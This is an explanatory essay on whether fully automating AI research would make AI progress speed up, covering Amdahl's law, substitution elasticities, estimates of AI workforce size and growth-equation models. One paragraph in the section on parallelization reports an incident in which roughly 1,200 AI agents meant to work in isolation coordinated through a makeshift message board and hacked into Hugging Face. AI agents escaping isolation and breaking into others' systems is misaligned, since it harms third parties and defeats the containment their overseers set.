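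For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines and buildings. A review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms that buy more machines also give them new tasks, which makes replacing workers look easier than it would be if the division of tasks stayed fixed.

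They also point to computers' share of income in the private economy, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1. It is fairly good evidence, because computers took on new tasks over those years, which by itself would have raised their share.

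Still, most AI research takes place on computers, while the wider economy includes nursing, building and many other jobs that computing can do little to replace. A laboratory with good automatic tests might therefore have a much higher σ than the economy around it. But the last tasks left to humans might be the ones that have no such tests.

None of these studies compares AI researchers with human ones. To make that comparison, Benjamin Jones suggests splitting a research goal into tasks, varying the work that goes into each, and seeing how the result changes. PaperBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published machine-learning research, would be a starting point because it already splits 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The experiment would still have to include choosing what to study, which PaperBench leaves out because its papers already exist.

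### The "bet against Amdahl's law"

The argument about substitution also recurred in the discussion under Steve Newman's post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Newman asked readers to imagine that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but offers little or no improvement at the other 10. If those 10 make up 1 per cent of the workload, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

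One commenter countered that human research might be slow mainly because people are bad at one particular task, so an AI system that was good at it could speed up everything. Newman answered that no single task holds human research back that much.

A stronger reply was that Newman's imaginary AI would fall short of the "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027*, which can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. If the superhuman researcher worked 30 times as fast as people, it would finish even the 10 awkward activities 30 times as fast, without being any better at them. That would raise the cap from 100 to 3,000. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the point more generally by reading each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant ability. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo people even at the task that would otherwise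 slow the work down, so no step is left for humans.

A commenter supported this reply with a thought experiment about pure mathematics. Suppose someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at a thousand times normal speed. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but the copies could do all of them, so the variety of the work wouldn't hold them back. The commenter thought a shortage of computing power might still limit AI research, which is a separate objection from Amdahl's law as applied to human work.

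Newman replied that he expected AI to be bad at certain activities for some time, and that extra speed or extra copies might not help. Many fast AI systems that chose poor experiments might be of little use, so a laboratory would still need people to choose the experiments. He accepted that a laboratory can make up for low quality with quantity to some extent, for instance by having many copies vote or by generating many answers and testing them. But very large speedups would require this to keep working without steeply diminishing returns. In economic terms, he was suggesting that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low for judgement.

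Newman came to accept that this rejoinder applies only to a laboratory that has not yet reached the milestone. In his follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he added that such broad definitions might make the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman pointed out that, if so, the people building the first one would need to create something close to superhuman at everything without already having one to help them.

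Newman remained unsure whether such large speedups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human expertise. He knew of no complete public list of the activities that go into a new model, which makes it hard to say which ones might hold up the rest. He was also unsure how fast AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. These are the tasks where many AI attempts are the poorest substitute for a person's judgement.

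## How fast could a laboratory run without human researchers?

If AI could do even the messy tasks well, no step in a laboratory would have to wait for a person. The pace of research would then jump once, even if the AI researchers never improved themselves. The size of the jump would depend on how many AI researchers the laboratory could run and how much research they could do with its computers and data in a year.

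### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one after another. By their figures, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. They also need to know how many tokens correspond to one researcher's day of work. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues divide by that number:

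10^13 tokens per day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The true number of tokens per researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The estimate depends on an expert-level AI system costing about as much to run as today's systems. This may be optimistic, because a system might have to write far more to do a good researcher's day of work than models write in eight hours on the benchmark. The estimate also allocates to research all the computing power that OpenAI has for running its models, leaving none for customers. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as many tokens, and research got a tenth of the computing power, the workforce would shrink to 20,000, which is still larger than the present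 research staff of a leading company.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. They allow that, although the copies would together do as much work as a million people, research as a whole might go only ten times as fast. A company that used to have 1,000 researchers would then have a thousand times as much labour but make progress only ten times as fast.

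### Why the pace rises so much less

Part of the reason is that researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two teams make the same discovery in the same month. Economists often allow for this by assuming that the pace of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) is usually below 1. Tadepalli calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make research ten times as fast. If duplication were the only obstacle, a thousandfold increase in labour that made research ten times as fast would imply a λ of about a third.

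Making researchers faster leads to less duplicated work than adding more of them. A researcher who works 100 times as fast can learn from each result before choosing the next step, whereas 100 researchers who start together may all choose the same one. But the fast researcher still has to wait for the results.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual formula still overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Under that formula, for any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. Trammell gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several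 rounds.

He therefore proposes that today's tools set a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Adding researchers helps only up to that ceiling, unless someone improves the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. He thinks fields have usually had too few researchers for the ceiling to matter, but an automated laboratory with millions of AI researchers could reach it.

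Trammell finds two sources of such a ceiling in AI research. One is that some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes something like a faster chip. A laboratory also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to try.

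The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AI may be much better at this than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

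Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, but says that today's AI teams are much less varied.

AI agents can already coordinate in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This is some evidence that large groups of agents don't just get in each other's way, but it may not carry over to research, which often lacks the clear goal of a break-in.

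Nobody has measured the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would also bear on what happens after the initial jump. The ceiling would never limit progress if it rose at least as fast as the AI workforce grew, but a slower rise could delay or prevent further acceleration.

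### The slow company

One way to judge the size of the jump is to imagine it in reverse. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland, develops this idea by comparing three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100, a widely used AI chip.

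| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that hired rapidly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

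AutomatedCorp represents a fully automated company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. They get 50 years of working time in one calendar year, but to them the company's 10 million chips seem to run at one-fiftieth of their actual speed. They do as much work as 10 million human researchers, which is close to the central estimate of Chan and colleagues.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if having slower, fewer and less able researchers makes a company ten times slower, then having faster, more numerous and better ones should speed it up by at least about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. This is a large speedup, but far smaller than the increase in research labour, which is 2,500-fold even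 before counting its higher quality.

The argument depends on the gain from more labour being about as large as the loss from less, which may not be the case. A farmer who would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water would hardly grow any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI companies are in the farmer's position, partly because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so the field can't have stayed at one ideal balance between people and machines. He also imagines that aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people could use the farmer's argument to conclude that researchers working at human speed would hardly help.

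He makes some allowance for crowding. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies the staff by only 5, and the step to AutomatedCorp multiplies it by 50. If λ is 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, each increase is worth about a factor of three. He also accepts that a week is an awkwardly short time to get anything started, which would make SlowCorp look worse than it should, so he suggests giving it two weeks.

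Readers raised further problems in the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*. One pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and wouldn't know how to use them, because today's methods suit today's mix of people and machines. A SlowCorp that had always had that mix would have learned to automate its routine experiments and would do much better, though the commenter found it impossible to guess how much. Another noted that using ten times as many chips generally doesn't make a training run ten times as fast, since the chips have to exchange data. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore such hardware problems, but this commenter couldn't. If other people's guesses about SlowCorp also include these problems, those guesses exaggerate the value of labour.

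### What remains when people are gone

Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory without human researchers would still be limited by the steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 days of coding and similar work, 20 days of human judgement and 30 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the coding almost instantly, the project takes 50 days and the laboratory is twice as fast. If AI makes the judgements almost instantly too, the project takes 30 days and the laboratory is 3.3 times as fast as it was originally. After that, the laboratory could only get faster by running fewer or shorter experiments.

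Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what would happen in a laboratory if 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra computers.

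Most of the five said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a queue of jobs waiting for machines, so plentiful labour would not bring enormous speedups. Another warned that the copies might be hard to organise and might be slowed down by having to review one another's code.

They thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while the most optimistic thought 60 years of progress might take three. A third expected three years of progress in less than four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, a speedup of tenfold at first and about threefold over the longer period.

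The interviewees disagreed most about how much more a laboratory could learn from the same computers. They estimated that bug-free experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by anywhere from 5 per cent to a factor of five. Their estimates for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of ten. One said that choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could matter a great deal.

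Five interviewees are too few to represent the profession, and the interviewers found them through their own contacts. Forethought thinks their views are most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents did most of the coding. Still, the interviewees had direct experience of waiting for experiments, which most people who build economic models of AI research lack.

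### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing power?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also applies to research labour and experimental compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses to test ideas. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about each experiment. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

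Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The economists looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee in response. A larger increase implied a higher σ.

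In their first version, the input is the amount of computing power, and they estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a huge AI workforce could speed up research a great deal using the chips a company already has.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As those runs grow, the experiments must grow too, so each one becomes more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. On this measure, the price of experiments rose relative to that of researchers, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when they can't do without something. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

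Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. Instead, the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, even though that number is what the second version is about.

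Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two sources may divide the spending differently. Replacing one constant ratio with another would not affect Whitfill and Wu's results, but a ratio that had changed over the decade could affect both.

It is easier to calculate how low σ would have to be to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the formula for substitution and gives labour and computing equal weight. The table shows how fast software progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips.

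| σ between labour and computing | Maximum pace (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists have estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, research could reach at most roughly 6 times its present pace. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 times implausible, and one below 30 times doubtful, because researchers with unlimited time could improve so many parts of the work. It therefore estimates that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This reasoning is partly circular, since anyone who expects a low maximum could use the same table to choose a low σ.

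Forethought's other reasons are stronger. The economic estimates usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. And the estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, which would also help answer the objection that today's methods suit today's mix of people and machines.

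### Small experiments and large ones

When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same number of chips. Greenblatt imagines AutomatedCorp training a system roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week with 100 chips.

Software improvements do not help a laboratory run more experiments if the only informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs use the same improved software and become more ambitious too. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether they must.

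Small experiments can fail to predict the results of large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees observed that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that could train only small models might have tried the idea and dropped it. In an interview quoted in the online discussion of Greenblatt's post, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones, and that developers keep training big models partly to check for this.

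On the other hand, researchers have long predicted some properties of large models from very small ones, and many ideas from the early 2010s onwards are still in use. Forethought also notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought says it didn't. A possible answer, suggested by a commenter on Greenblatt's post, is that larger machines may have made new algorithmic ideas possible. In that case, algorithms would have improved more slowly over the past decade if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

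Greenblatt proposed that an automated company could get around this problem by perfecting its methods on a training run about a thousand times smaller than the largest possible one. He estimated that this would set the company back by slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. If research went 20 times as fast, the company could make up the loss in about two and a half months. The plan would fail if some important ability appears only in larger models.

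The evidence doesn't justify treating computing power as either a hard limit or a minor constraint. Forethought cautiously estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could make training at least 100,000 times as effective in under a year, despite limited computing power.

### Time on the calendar

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips may have to wait for training runs to finish. AI systems that think 50 times as fast as human researchers could do more than 12 years' worth of human thinking during a three-month run. They could work on other projects in the meantime, but they couldn't use the new model until it was ready.

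Long training runs limit how often a laboratory can produce a new model, but not necessarily how much each model improves on the last. If the AIs doing the research made twice as much progress between runs, annual progress could double even if runs stayed the same length. But Chan and colleagues warn that long runs could limit the pace even if the gap in ability between successive models grew.

They describe two ways to reduce the waiting. A company can keep improving a model after its main training, for instance by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools, without starting again. It can also make training more efficient, so that a model reaches the same ability after a shorter run. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system whose algorithmic improvements have already cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

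Companies competing for the best model are tempted to use any efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead of shortening the run, and they have usually had good reason to. An automated laboratory might choose differently if shorter runs let it learn faster. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these slow processes would hold back research, and they don't know how much the workarounds can help.

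### Data and quick answers

AI models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may not be able to fill the gap, since it is hard to write useful examples for a system that already does the task better than any person.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found another source of training data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the result. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change some training code, run it, and see whether the model learns faster. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data might not hold research back.

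Biology research is harder to speed up because cells grow at their own speed and experiments on them give noisy results. One of Forethought's interviewees made a similar point about robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control, which all need measurements from the physical world. This researcher thought a company with a vast supply of AI labour should use it to design laboratories that give physical results much faster. Until such laboratories existed, AI could become far better at writing and testing code while its knowledge of biology improved slowly.

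A fully automated laboratory would therefore speed up most where a computer can check the answer, which includes much of AI research. But a test may show that a new model solves more programming problems without showing whether it gives better advice or is safer to use. Tasks that a computer can't check are hard to automate, and AI systems may still be slow to learn them after they are automated.

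### Were people the main bottleneck?

In the 100-day project, people's judgement takes 20 days and experiments take 30. Once AI has taken over the coding, eliminating the time spent on judgement would make the laboratory 3.3 times as fast as it was originally, while eliminating the wait for experiments would make it 5 times as fast. Experiments therefore delay this project more than judgement does, but judgement could easily cause the longer delay in a project that needed only small, quick experiments. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that coding time was usually the main constraint on small experiments, and AI agents have since taken over much of the coding.

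How much faster a laboratory gets by removing people also depends on its other bottlenecks. Suppose the laboratory could learn just as much in a fifth of the experimental time, so that the 30 days become 6. The project would then take 26 days with people making the judgements and 6 days without them. Full automation would make the laboratory more than 4 times as fast as partial automation, compared with 1.7 times when the experiments took 30 days.

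Automated researchers might find that improvement by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and catching errors before they waste a week of computing. Full automation would then remove one bottleneck and ease the next. This is the most plausible route to the upper end of the estimates, though the five interviewees disagreed widely about it. But people could also improve their experiments before full automation by using an AI system's advice on which ones to run.

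The claim that human steps limit the speed of a partly automated laboratory holds up, but computing power, elapsed time and slow data would still limit the laboratory once those steps were gone. Available guesses for the first jump in speed range from 2 to 20 times the present pace. Two companies with the same AI system could gain very different amounts from dismissing their last human researchers, and the one with more chips to test its ideas would usually gain more.

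## Why would progress feed on itself once AI does all the research?

Removing the last people from a laboratory would make research faster once. For the pace to keep rising after that, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. A better AI system helps by enlarging or improving the AI workforce. But every discovery leaves one fewer to make, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. AI research has used up some of its easy gains too. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, improvements that a laboratory can make only once.

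### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on innovation in the 1990s. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

A is software quality, a single number for how good and efficient AI systems are on fixed hardware, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is effective research labour, whether from people or AI systems. λ again measures how strongly the pace of research responds to more labour. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

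Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is a natural measure of the pace of AI progress:

Growth rate = E^λ / A^β

When people do the research, E depends on hiring. If the staff stays the same size, E is constant and the growth rate falls as A rises. Chan and colleagues use a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality roughly halves the growth rate. If one doubling took 4.5 months, the next would take about 9 months and the one after that about 18. With their λ of 1.40, the laboratory would need about 65 per cent more researchers after every doubling to keep its pace. AI companies have hired very quickly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Tadepalli cites.

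### Researchers made of software

A fully automated laboratory can get more research labour without hiring anyone. Suppose it finds a way to run an equally capable AI system on half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so doubling the software's efficiency has doubled the laboratory's research labour.

Other improvements produce a more capable system from the same amount of training, instead of a cheaper one. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains also increase the effective number of researchers in proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to:

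A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate now rises with A. Economists usually express this through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of research, and each doubling of A comes sooner than the last. When r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research and its workforce keeps growing.

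This is the mathematical case for a difference in kind. With the same β and λ, a laboratory with a fixed human staff could slow down while one with an AI staff sped up.

To calculate how quickly progress would speed up, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

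The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double training efficiency. The second doubling would then take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on. The growth rate would reach ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings would take about 17 months in total. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

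The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it holds r constant. It also starts from today's pace, so it doesn't include any initial speedup from removing people from the research. If full automation first made research five times as fast, the 17 months would shrink to about three and a half.

The value of λ has the opposite effect. Economists normally keep it at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work, whereas a λ of 1.40 means doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.39, the growth rate would take about 44 months to rise tenfold.

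### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. This works when progress is steady, because E^λ must then grow as fast as A^β, which happens when software quality grows r times as fast as research effort. According to Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, the usual inference is that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the feedback loop should accelerate once better algorithms supply the research labour themselves.

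Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli lists their estimate alongside several others, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess.

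| What improved | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software in several areas | Forethought | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

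Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. The 90 per cent interval for Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, 0.38 to 2.71, is even wider than the two in the table. Cunningham and colleagues count both computing power and people as research inputs. They assume that these inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes their version of r exactly 1.

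These estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and larger machines may have made some of the software gains possible. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower in a laboratory whose supply of chips is fixed or growing slowly, and those are the conditions under which a feedback loop that runs on software alone would operate.

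Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training and leave out later training and better tools for the model. They may also undervalue gains in ability. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, the equation understates how much a more capable AI system adds to research.

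The count of researchers is also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted everyone who had published in a subfield, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. This would distort the estimate of r only if the number of people missed grew at a different rate from the number counted, and it could make the estimate too high or too low.

It is also unclear what A should measure. The efficiency of running AI systems determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have, but most existing estimates use the efficiency of training them. Tadepalli relies mainly on running efficiency and gets an r barely above 1. Measuring intelligence directly would be harder still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength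 have risen exponentially. Whether progress looks steady or explosive can therefore depend on the scale.

Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what happens when progress speeds up tenfold. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because physics and computation limit how good software can get. Nobody knows how much progress would come before then. On balance, the estimates suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty, and the bias from growing computing power is a serious reason to distrust them.

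### The loop with people still in it

Combining the growth equation with the formula for substitution between human and AI work can also show what happens when AI does only part of the research. The results below come from that calculation, not from a published finding.

Take first the case in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so that AI work can make up for scarce human work moderately well. Let s be AI's share of research, in the sense that 1 per cent more AI work raises total research effort by s per cent. If the human staff stays the same size and the amount of AI work grows in proportion to A, total effort grows as A^s. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to:

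A^(sλ − β)

Progress accelerates if sλ is larger than β, so s must be above β/λ, or 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' values, the threshold is 1.01/1.40, or about 72 per cent. The table applies their 4.5-month first doubling to laboratories with different AI shares.

| AI share of research (s) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until the pace has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
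| 0% | 201% | never |
| 50% | 124% | never |
| 72% | 100% | never |
| 80% | 93% | 55 months |
| 90% | 84% | 25 months |
| 99% | 77% | 18 months |
| 100% | 76% | 17 months |

Here the important change comes at 72 per cent automation, where progress stops slowing and starts accelerating. Going from 99 per cent to full automation means progress reaches the tenfold pace less than a month sooner.

This threshold depends entirely on r. At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, acceleration would begin once AI's share passed 53 per cent. The share would have to pass 79 per cent at their estimate for computer vision, 1.26, and 93 per cent at Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07. If r is below 1, even full automation would not produce acceleration.

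Like the p in Amdahl's law, s is not the share of code that AI writes. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a laboratory divides its budget well, each input's contribution to research matches its share of the spending. By that measure, a company where AI wrote nearly all the code could still have a low s if it spent most of its research budget on people and experiments. The calculation above leaves out experiments, so it makes acceleration look easier than it would be in practice.

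When σ is below 1, however, human work sets a ceiling on research effort, and each further increase in AI work adds less than the one before. AI's effective share of research, s, falls towards zero as AI work becomes abundant, and the acceleration stops once s drops below 72 per cent.

The next table shows how this happens when σ is 0.5 and the laboratory automates part of its work but never any more. λ and β are unchanged.

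| Share of the original work that AI takes over | Growth in software quality before the acceleration ends | Highest pace reached (starting pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7-fold | 1.5 |
| 99% | 38-fold | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 386-fold | 6.5 |
| 100% | does not end | no limit |

After the peak, each doubling takes longer than the last, eventually about twice as long. The laboratory is then in the same position as one with a fixed human staff and no AI. Any fixed share of human work, however small, eventually has this effect, even if r is very high, so in this case the dividing line is at full automation.

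Even so, the slowdown may be a long way off. If a laboratory had automated 99.9 per cent of its work, its software quality would double more than eight times before its progress began to slow. Its pace would peak at 6.5 times the starting pace, while a fully automated laboratory with equally good software would have reached about 10 times. For most of the time before that peak, an outsider could easily mistake one laboratory for the other.

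### When automation keeps spreading

A laboratory whose AI systems were improving this much would probably give them more of the remaining work. The slowdown in the last table depends on the human share staying fixed, and it might not happen if that share keeps shrinking.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Their model covers the whole economy. Discoveries in one field of research help other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years. This suggests that a few remaining human tasks need not prevent explosive growth, but the simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.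 It therefore can't show that a partly automated AI laboratory would achieve explosive progress on its own.

Tadepalli's model addresses that question more closely. In it, the human share of AI research keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates only if two conditions hold.

AI has to become more efficient fast enough for the growing AI workforce to more than offset the increasing difficulty of research, which is the requirement that r be above 1. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. If each 1 per cent rise in software quality, A, shrinks that share by μ (mu) per cent, then μ must exceed (1 − σ)β/λ. With Chan and colleagues' values for β and λ and a σ of 0.5, every doubling of software quality would have to remove at least 22 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks.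 If σ were close to zero, the figure would be at least 39 per cent.

Rapid progress on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, the tasks humans still do hold back everything else. If it learns new tasks but never becomes more efficient at any of them, the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more work. The second failure could also happen under full automation, because an AI workforce that can do everything but never grows or improves is in the same position as a human staff of fixed size.

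Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

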